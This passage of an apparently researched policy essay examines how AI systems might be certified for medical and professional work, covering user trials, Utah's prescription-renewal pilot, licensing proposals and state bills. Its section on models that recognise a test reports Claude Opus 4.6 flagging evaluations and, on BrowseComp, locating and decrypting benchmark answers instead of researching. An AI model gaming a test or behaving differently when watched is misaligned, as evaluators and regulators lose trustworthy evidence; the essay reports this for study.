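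Choosing the best of many runs, which can inflate an exam score, also weakens the zero-failure bound. Suppose a system fails at random 1 per cent of the time and its developer tries it at ten settings that make no real difference. The chance that at least one setting produces no failures on 299 tasks is 40 per cent, the same as with ten fields.

If the certification body knows there were ten attempts, it can correct for this by raising the number of tasks to 528. It's simpler to allow only one run on a sealed set, as in the accountancy test, and let the developer compare settings on practice tasks. Published results usually don't give enough information for a correction. Anand also audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

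## Trials with real users and supervised practice

A system may pass 528 sealed tasks without a failure, but those tasks were all written out in full. Patients and clients don't describe their problems as completely. One forgets to mention that she takes blood thinners, another treats advice to see a doctor today as permission to wait until Monday, and a third has a problem that was not in the job logs the testers sampled. Even if the system can give the right answer in all three cases, the person may still come to harm. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to let people use the system and record what they do.

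### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial from Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that people might notice at home. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the possible conditions for each scenario.

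The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used their usual resources at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
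|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o as the patient, consulting a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show why the models' knowledge often didn't reach users' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly because users hadn't told them everything. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users then ignored many of the correct suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right, compared with 39 per cent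 of the conditions in users' final answers, so users could hardly tell good suggestions from bad. The models also made mistakes of their own. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary testing would have given little warning of how badly some users did. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions, while the people using it for the matching scenario scored below 20 per cent. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions was also unrelated, scenario by scenario, to that of real people. This weakens the case for testing client work by having a second model play the client.

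The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores on medical benchmarks would carry over to real users. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with a real headache might have pressed harder for an answer. The scoring probably favored the models working alone, since an answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But none of this explains why people with a search engine did better than those using the models on the same scenarios under the same scoring.

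A certification body could afford to repeat this kind of trial. The payments came to about £2,900, and the researchers collected their data in under eight weeks. The body could ask for a new trial with each major version of any public-facing system.

### Advising clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where many patients are treated by a clinical officer with a three-year diploma and never see a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and offers advice. The clinician can ignore the advice, so the model never acts on its own.

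*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, published by OpenAI and Penda in July 2025, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Clinicians' errors don't always harm patients, though, because many people recover from a fever or a cough whatever the clinician writes down.

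A later trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use an almost identical tool, running on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

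Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinician did not. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent. The margin of error ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so the trial did not establish any benefit.

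The tool did improve reviewers' ratings of the clinicians' work. In the records of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers found the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had the tool, and the same was true of the treatment plan. A certification body that had seen only these ratings, or the error rates from 2025, would probably have expected the tool to make patients healthier. The failure rate was 2 per cent, however, which left little room for improvement, and Penda already audited its clinicians regularly. Clinics with weaker supervision might gain more.

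Clinicians often did not use the tool's good advice. The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's decision to follow or ignore it was justified in only 28 per cent. A certificate for the tool's advice would therefore be weak evidence of the quality of care at a clinic that uses it.

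The tool's defenders can point to individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart and would have sent the child home. The tool prompted a second look, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A trial with a 14-day follow-up might have missed that benefit, since a child with a heart defect can seem well for much longer.

Rare harms are just as hard to detect. The trial had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not prove the tool is as safe as ordinary care. They estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would require more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would have taken about two years and five months.

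### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further and is preparing to let AI systems make some medical decisions themselves. In October 2025 the state signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, and the prescription renewal service opened in January 2026. A resident verifies their identity, shows the label of their current medicine and answers questions. The system then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it can't change the dose. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Controlled drugs are not eligible.

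Doctronic had supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care visits. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of them. But these patients had new complaints, so the study could not show whether the system would notice that a patient should stop a drug they had taken for years.

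The state therefore required supervision in three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This phase was originally due to end after 250 cases, or little more than one per drug on the list. The state now requires 250 cases for each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must also approve the move to phase two.

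Accounts of phase two differ. Healthesystems describes a review of every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the prescription has gone out, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10 per cent sample. If reviewers found no dangerous renewals, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of dangerous renewals below 0.3 per cent for 1,000 reviews, but only below 3 per cent for 100.

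According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two approved. This measure favours the system, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried, so the second review could add approvals but not remove them.

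In the other 28 per cent of cases the system did not recommend renewal, which physicians thought was right 69 per cent of the time and overcautious the rest of the time. Across all cases, the system and the first physician agreed about 85 per cent of the time. The agreement expected by chance was about 61 per cent, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. This is reassuring about the system, but if physicians often disagree about routine renewals, agreeing with one is weak evidence of being right. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

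According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but outside testers trying to manipulate the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied with a complaint that the board had acted outside a public meeting, but promised to involve it more in reviewing pilots. The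 two sides later set up a joint working group.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. It quotes Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Bressman wants AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, but he does not oppose it.

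The board's concern about outdated treatment is the hardest for the pilot to address. Each renewal may look reasonable to the physician who reviews it, but repeated renewals may still cause harm. Utah partly addresses this by requiring a visit to a clinician after a limited number of refills, but reviewing decisions one at a time can't show whether that limit is low enough.

In July 2026 physicians were still approving every refill, but the company expected to move to automatic renewals soon. The agreement's first term ended in October, and any extension required a new decision from the state. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the programme but removed two drugs, which the state's FAQ lists as butalbital and flecainide.

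A second company, Nolla Health, began a bolder pilot on 5 October. Its system examines a scan of the patient's face and writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and those for the next 400 in weekly batches after they go out. From then on, a physician reviews at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. Even if the first 100 contain no mistakes, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. That rate may be tolerable when the likely side effects are redness and peeling, but not for a heart drug.

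### What supervised practice can certify

Staged supervision produces evidence that exams and work samples don't. In Utah's first phase, the system decides on a real patient's request and a physician then accepts or corrects the decision, so the state has a record of the decision and the physician's response. In the Nairobi trial, by contrast, patients' outcomes reflected the combined effect of the model's advice and the clinician's judgement.

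With enough cases, a certifier could state how often physicians accept the decisions this version of Doctronic's system makes when it renews a listed group of drugs for Utah residents. The certificate would cover only that use, and the data would not support a claim about new prescriptions or about the injectable drugs that Doctronic left off its list. The state's agreements are similarly narrow. Each covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and none is an endorsement.

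The evidence also stops applying if the system changes. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found it overcautious. That might help patients, but the tuned system would approve cases that the tested version had passed to a doctor, borderline cases where mistakes are most likely. A certifier should at least restart the count for these cases. Some proposals for licensing AI systems also include a supervised period and would need a similar rule.

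### A sepsis alarm at another hospital

Even a narrow system can lose much of its accuracy in a new place. Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records to American hospitals, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for distinguishing patients with and without sepsis. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

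At the warning level tested, Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only 7 per cent of sepsis cases involved a patient whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated in time. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before relying on it. If so, each hospital was running a different system, and Epic's own figures did not describe any of them.

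The sepsis model had a single task and a fixed set of inputs, and hospitals could check its warnings against what later happened to the patient. A general-purpose model can encounter unfamiliar conditions in far more ways. A body that certified one based on a trial in Nairobi or Salt Lake City should expect the model's performance to change elsewhere, and would have to collect local results to measure the change.

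### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which is a further reason to prefer evidence from use. Drivers similarly check their mirrors more often during the driving test than they do a year later. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes early tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, because the model's output often mentioned that it was probably in a test.

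In March, Anthropic reported a stranger case with the same model in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. BrowseComp is a set of hard questions that require long web searches. On two of them, the model inferred that the question came from a benchmark, identified which one, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. The answers were correct, but the model had not done the research the test was meant to measure.

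Evaluators worry mainly that a model will behave more safely in tests than in use. It is less clear whether recognising a test also makes a model more competent. If a model checks its arithmetic more carefully when a prompt looks like an exam, its score will overstate the quality of its everyday work. Testers could look for this by presenting the same tasks as a test and as ordinary requests, then comparing the scores.

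Trials with real users largely avoid the problem because the requests come from people who want something done. A supervised pilot can reintroduce the problem if the system receives different instructions while physicians are checking its work. Regulators should require the system to receive the same prompts and data before and after supervision is relaxed, so that nothing in them indicates whether it is being supervised.

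### Slow, local and soon out of date

Trials take much longer than exams. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling in July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted their paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Neither trial tested a model newer than GPT-4o, which a hospital would be unlikely to choose today.

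Each trial also covers only one setting. Penda's clinics are private, urban and well audited, and a tool that made little difference there might do more good, or more harm, in a rural public clinic with one overworked clinician. Running trials in every kind of clinic would help, but the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the last results came in.

A certification body can save some of this time by keeping the records. When a developer releases a new version, the body could run it on past requests and compare its decisions with the old version's and the physicians'. If the two versions disagreed on 2 per cent of 5,000 renewals, physicians would have to review only those 100 cases to find out whether the new version was better.

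This works for prescription renewals as long as the new version asks the same questions, because most of the facts are then already in the file. It works much less well for a chatbot that interviews a patient, because a new version may ask a question the old one didn't, and the records don't contain the patient's answer.

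## Licences and certificates, proposed and in force

Eric Bressman, the doctor who said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, thinks software could hold a licence if it had to earn one. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposed a licensing procedure modelled on the one for clinicians, two months before Utah's prescription service opened.

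They were responding to a problem at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical software as a device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises why device review suits general-purpose models badly. The FDA expects to review a device once, but developers keep changing their models. A device's label names its use, but nobody can list in advance everything a model might do if it can read scans, choose drug doses and counsel patients. The FDA also expects one manufacturer to be in control, but a model may come from one company, get further training from a second and run with plug-ins from a third.

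The alternative, as Dattani and Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, describe it, would work like this:

1. The developer applies for a core licence for its base model and lists the competencies it claims.
2. The model takes tests of those competencies, a sort of national board exam for AI.
3. It works under supervision in an accredited health system, in what the proposal calls a "residency".
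4. The licence lists the functions the model may perform, such as interpreting images, with the patients and the degree of autonomy allowed for each.
5. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow on its own site, watches the results and can switch the model off.
6. Every year the model takes updated tests and a board reviews its clinical results. The board also handles complaints, and can put the model on probation, demand a patch or revoke the licence.

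The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for mistakes in high-risk functions. The developer would be liable for mistakes in low-risk functions where the model has more autonomy. A public database would list models that had been disciplined, so a hospital could find out about problems another hospital had had with a model.

The residency and the complaints board supply two things that an exam result lacks. The core licence is the weak point because it attaches to the base model and so covers both good and bad harnesses. The hospital's own checks might catch a bad harness, but a small clinic may not have the staff to do such checks.

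In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial the journal published alongside the proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the idea a "clever thought experiment". They agree that a licence would be more flexible than device review, and think existing rules can handle most single-purpose tools. But they expect that some central regulator would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before anyone used it. They also call responsibility for errors a thorny question, and doubt it would be easy to build medical boards with the necessary expertise in AI.

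Rittenberg and colleagues too readily assume that models' errors are like human errors, such as gaps in knowledge or lapses of judgement. A medical board knows from long experience the mistakes that badly trained doctors make. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, as the Potemkin study suggests but doesn't prove, that experience is a poor guide to what the supervisors should look for.

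### A licence for one clinic

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a stricter version in the journal JAMA in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman explained how it would work at a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians.

The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty boards. About half of human candidates would fail this rule on any one exam, but few leading models would, since the four in the Japanese study scored over 95 per cent on their exam in 2025. The rule also has to specify the comparison group, since GPT-4's rank on the bar exam depended on which group was used.

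The assessment therefore depends mostly on the next stage, in which the system treats a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians review its cases. If the clinic wants evidence that the system makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 per cent of visits, it needs 299 reviewed visits without one. At 20 visits a day, that takes three working weeks, which is practical. But 299 visits to one clinic will include few strokes and perhaps no meningitis, so the result would mostly reflect how the system handles coughs, blood pressure and diabetes.

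The system would then get a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope. It would be monitored during the licence period, and the licence would expire after a year or two unless the regulator renewed it.

Handing over cases is itself a skill, and the clinic can measure it during the supervised period by counting the patients the system should have passed to a human but didn't. Reviewers who check only the system's final advice could miss these cases, because the advice may be reasonable for the illness the system diagnosed, even if that diagnosis is wrong.

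Emanuel has since said that human oversight may make results worse as models become more accurate (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*), presumably because clinicians will sometimes overrule correct decisions. This is an argument against permanent supervision and a reason for the clinic to record each of the system's decisions before a clinician sees it, as Utah does in its first phase.

Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, which would charge developers fees, set benchmarks with the bodies that accredit hospitals and residencies, and issue certificates that bind the states. States would keep control of matters such as supervision and enforcement but would not certify competence.

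### Bills in the states

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, offers a model bill to state legislators who would rather not wait for Congress. The bill would license the company running an AI system instead of the system itself.

A new company would normally hold a provisional licence for at least two years, during which the state could limit where it works, how many patients it sees and which conditions it treats, and could require physicians to review some of its decisions. It would get a full licence if it performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider and met the state's other safety benchmarks. It would then report its performance every year, and the state could suspend the licence if results got worse. The company would also need malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000. A model has no career for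 professional discipline to threaten, but licensing partly makes up for this by putting the company's money at risk.

Other parts of the bill would weaken the evidence behind a licence. If the state took more than 90 days to decide on a complete application (120 if it needed an ethics review), the company could get a temporary licence based on its own sworn statement. A state would generally have to recognise a full licence from another state without a new provisional period, unless the other state's rules were materially less protective. Epic's sepsis model illustrates the risk of skipping that period, since it was far less accurate at one university's hospital than Epic had reported.

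The bill would also give companies "universal practice authority", which covers any act that meets the standard of care and fits the model's validated specifications, training data and intended use, as the company submitted them. This would limit a narrow tool tightly, but the limit on a general-purpose model would depend on how broadly the company describes the intended use and whether the state demands validation for each part of it. Any rule that materially restricted the scope of licensed systems would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and written findings of a patient-safety risk. Applicants for certification usually have to show that they are competent, but under this bill the state would have to show that a use is dangerous before restricting it.

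The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) contains many of the same provisions. According to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026), House lawmakers advanced it in March, when a Cicero lobbyist was the only speaker in favour. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, objected that no trained human would act as a safety check. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) lists the bill as in committee. ALEC, which circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, but it posts such drafts before its members vote on them.

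Other states are moving in the opposite direction. Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026), in force since April, bars any "nonhuman entity" from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant. The ban might not block a bill like Cicero's, because that bill would create a new kind of provider. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that a law in Washington state allows only a "human person" to practise as a nurse. California has gone further. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), from January 2027 health facilities there may not use AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people. Even a system that passed every stage of Bergman's procedure could not perform those functions independently there unless Congress overrode the state.

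### Khlaaf's case for one application at a time

All of these proposals assume that a regulator can say something useful about a model that does many things. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that it can't, at least not about the model as a whole. Khlaaf wrote the paper for Trail of Bits, a security company, and its subject is safety, meaning the prevention of harm to people, property and the environment. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

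1. Nobody can give assurance about a system without a stated operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which it is designed to work properly.
2. A general-purpose model has no operational design domain.
3. So people can assure such a model only for one application at a time.

The term "operational design domain" comes from self-driving cars. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so its makers have to state where and when it may drive itself. Khlaaf extends the idea to other AI systems by asking assessors to describe the field of use, the people involved and their roles, the points at which something could go wrong, the groups who might be harmed and the assets at stake. Within those limits, the assessors list the hazards and rate each one by severity and likelihood.

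The first premise is convincing, and it holds for competence as well as safety, because a failure rate means little until someone specifies which tasks it covers. That is also true of better models, so the argument still applies, although Khlaaf had GPT-3 and its contemporaries in mind.

One could object that states license physicians without limiting them to a specialty, so perhaps a board could certify a model just as broadly.

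A medical licence is broad, but employers, insurers and specialty boards limit what doctors do in practice, and doctors also hold themselves back. A dermatologist asked to remove an appendix would refuse, though the licence permits it. These limits allow the state to grant such a broad licence.

Developers sell general-purpose models as able to help with nearly anything, and there are few settled customs about what the models should turn down. A certification body would have to measure how reliably a model declines work beyond its competence, for example by mixing 300 such cases into a test and counting how many it declines. Even a perfect result would cover only cases like those 300. Nobody can list every kind of work a model should refuse, so this test needs a defined domain too.

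Supporters of licensing can reply that a hospital committee can forbid a model to prescribe, or that a harness can reject everything except requests to renew a prescription. These outside restrictions work, but they define an operational design domain for the system. Bergman's licence for one clinic, with its list of permitted functions, also defines one. Bergman also objects to reviewing models before release, arguing that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", which is close to Khlaaf's view.

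The second premise is true of today's models, but only because nobody has defined a domain for one. A developer could try to define one by difficulty instead of profession. For their ability profiles, Zhou and colleagues rate questions on 18 scales, so a certificate might state its domain as all questions below level 2 on every scale, in any field. This is probably the most promising way to certify competence in untested fields, but it isn't good enough yet, because predictions from the profiles are less accurate on new benchmarks and a single scale covers knowledge of both medicine and law.

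Khlaaf supports the conclusion with the example of aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf adds that the same risk can have different causes and consequences in different applications. A student might lose a few marks for an invented citation, but a client could lose a case because of one in a court filing.

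Aviation also suggests a partial solution. American regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, and several aircraft can use the same engine, though each manufacturer still has to show that it works as installed. A certification body could similarly test a model once for things that every application needs, such as arithmetic and not inventing sources. Bressman and colleagues' core licence could become roughly this kind of certificate. Later applications would then be cheaper to certify, but each would still need its own test.

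Khlaaf leaves open how wide an application can be. The paper's list of examples includes both "Law" and "Human Health", though Khlaaf tells assessors to define the area to match the actual use. A certificate for the whole of law would have nearly all the problems of a certificate for everything. A workable rule is that an application is narrow enough when the certifying body can list its tasks and say roughly how often each comes up. Under this rule, a model could be certified to prepare year-end accounts for small companies, but not for accounting as a whole.

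Certifying an AI system is harder than certifying ordinary safety software. Engineers who write software for brakes or reactors can't show by testing alone that it almost never fails, so they also rely on strict development methods and, for some parts, mathematical proofs about the code. Khlaaf points out that these methods don't carry over to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Certifiers therefore have to rely on tests and monitoring, which must cover a large number of tasks to show that the failure rate is low.

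Under this argument, a certificate could cover medicine, law and accounting if the certifying body defined and tested an application in each, but good results in those three would not justify certifying the system for a fourth field.

### What existing schemes attest

Several schemes already issue AI-related approvals, audits or certificates, and these cover different things. A developer could display some of them next to its benchmark scores.

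| Scheme | Who or what it examines | What it can attest |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device clearance | One software product | That the product may be sold for a stated use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | That the organisation has a system for managing AI |
| EU requirements for outside evaluators | The evaluators | That they are qualified and independent |
| UK assurance roadmap | The market for assurance firms | Nothing about any product |
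| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Large AI developers | Their safety practice |
| Utah's agreements | One company's product | That the state will not enforce certain laws against it |

None of these licences or certificates attests that a model has expertise in several domains. Device clearance comes closest to certifying performance, but it covers one use at a time and is often granted because a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* tested general-purpose models on a task that specialised devices already do. It used only images of the retina, did not test the models in a working clinic, and did not assess the other requirements for a medical device, such as a quality-management system. A model that met all these requirements would be cleared only for eye screening.

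Many general-purpose assistants may never need FDA clearance. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician who works for an AI company explains that the FDA changed its guidance in January. Software now falls outside device regulation if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation, as with a warning about drug interactions. This is sensible if the doctor does review it. But a buyer shouldn't take the lack of an FDA objection as a sign that anyone has checked how good the advice is.

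ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, much as ISO 9001 is for how it manages quality. Khlaaf distinguishes such standards from risk assessments, which examine a particular system. A law firm could have excellent, certified procedures for recording and correcting its AI's mistakes while using a model that makes many mistakes.

The EU's work is at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a workshop where 19 organisations discussed how to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's call for "domain expertise" applies to the evaluators, not the models. Evaluators assess systemic risks from the most powerful models, and a model could pose little systemic risk but still give poor tax advice. Meeting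 the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't certify competence either.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a British plan to help firms that check AI systems for others. It counts more than 524 companies in the wider assurance market and estimates that the market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024. Such firms might one day issue certificates of competence, and would then face the same problems of defining a domain and sampling from it.

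Utah's agreements look most like licences, but in law they are promises not to enforce certain rules. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists the medical, pharmacy and telehealth rules the state has set aside for each company. The evidence Utah collects under physicians' supervision is better than the evidence for any other scheme in the table, but it concerns narrow tasks such as renewing prescriptions.

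### The panel that would have verified AGI

For six months, OpenAI and Microsoft planned a much broader assessment. In October 2025 they revised the contract under which Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), so OpenAI had an interest in announcing it and Microsoft had an interest in disputing it. Under the revised contract, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025).

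Simon Willison, a programmer who has traced the history of the AGI clause, quotes a joint statement from February 2026 in which OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. They amended the contract again on 27 April. OpenAI (2026) presented the new agreement as a simplification. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that it removed the AGI clause, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce reaching AGI. No one was responsible for checking when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI.

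The panel would have struggled to apply the contract's definition of AGI, a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The experts would have needed a list of economically valuable work, a fair comparison with people for each kind, and a rule for what counted as "most". Even GDPval, OpenAI's own test of valuable work, covers only a small part of the work in its chosen occupations and leaves out physical jobs.

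A favourable verdict would also have been little use to anyone deciding whether to use the system in a particular field, because a system could outperform people at most economically valuable work and still be incompetent at medicine. The definition also compares the system with humans in general, most of whom are not doctors.

The companies dropped the clause for commercial reasons. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company now had guaranteed access and revenue "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". The episode suggests a difficulty for any certificate that could move billions of dollars, because both sides may prefer a fixed date to a judgement by a few experts that neither side controls.

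### What changes do to a certificate

Licences for people can last for years because people change slowly, and a doctor who passes an exam in June knows much the same medicine in August. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a regulator had licensed the first model for a year or two, as Bergman proposes, most of the licence's term would have remained when OpenAI released the second.

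If the regulator licensed only one version, the licence would lose most of its use within months. If it licensed the product name instead, the licence would soon cover a model that nobody had tested. The newer model would probably be better on average, but a patient on an unusual combination of drugs might be worse off without the regulator knowing.

Retesting every version takes time and gives weak systems more chances to pass by luck. If a new version came out every two months and needed three weeks of fully supervised visits, the clinic would spend about a third of the year reviewing every case. If six substandard versions each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 26 per cent.

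A regulator can reduce these costs by asking developers to keep the certified version available for a fixed period, say a year, and letting hospitals choose when to switch during that time. But patients would go on using an older model when a better one existed, so the regulator would need a fast route for changes that fix a known danger.

A certificate can also lapse when the model stays the same. The table lists suggested minimum steps for a certification body after each kind of change.

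| What changes | Least that the body should redo |
|---|---|
| The model version | The full test on unused tasks, then expert review of past cases where the two versions disagree |
| The harness, tools or reasoning settings | The full test, unless an earlier trial showed that this setting makes no difference |
| A few pages of the document library | The questions that depend on those pages, and a random sample of the rest |
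| The hospital or the kind of patient | A new supervised period on site |
| Nothing, but a year has passed | A fresh sample of recent cases |

The last row matters because the work changes as new drugs come out and legislatures amend tax laws. The Cicero bill mentions "model drift" as a reason to suspend a licence, but even a frozen model can become out of date.

Changes to the harness are the easiest to miss. A hospital's own technicians might connect the model to a new records system, or lower its reasoning setting to save money, without the developer knowing. The hospital should therefore have to report such changes. Bressman and colleagues' arrangement at least makes someone responsible for this, because a committee at each hospital oversees the model there.

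The hardest case is a company that builds its product on another company's model. Cicero's bill requires a licensed company to keep a record of every version of its system for two years, including its weights and instructions, so that investigators can replay what happened to a patient. But the requirement leaves out components that the company can't access, and the bill gives a general-purpose language model from an outside supplier as an example. In many products, that model reads the patient's answers and decides what to recommend. If the supplier replaced it in March and a patient was harmed in April, investigators couldn't rerun the decision even with the company's complete records. A regulator could close the gap by licensing only products whose supplier agrees to name each version, give notice before changing it and keep the old one available for as long as the company must keep its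 records.
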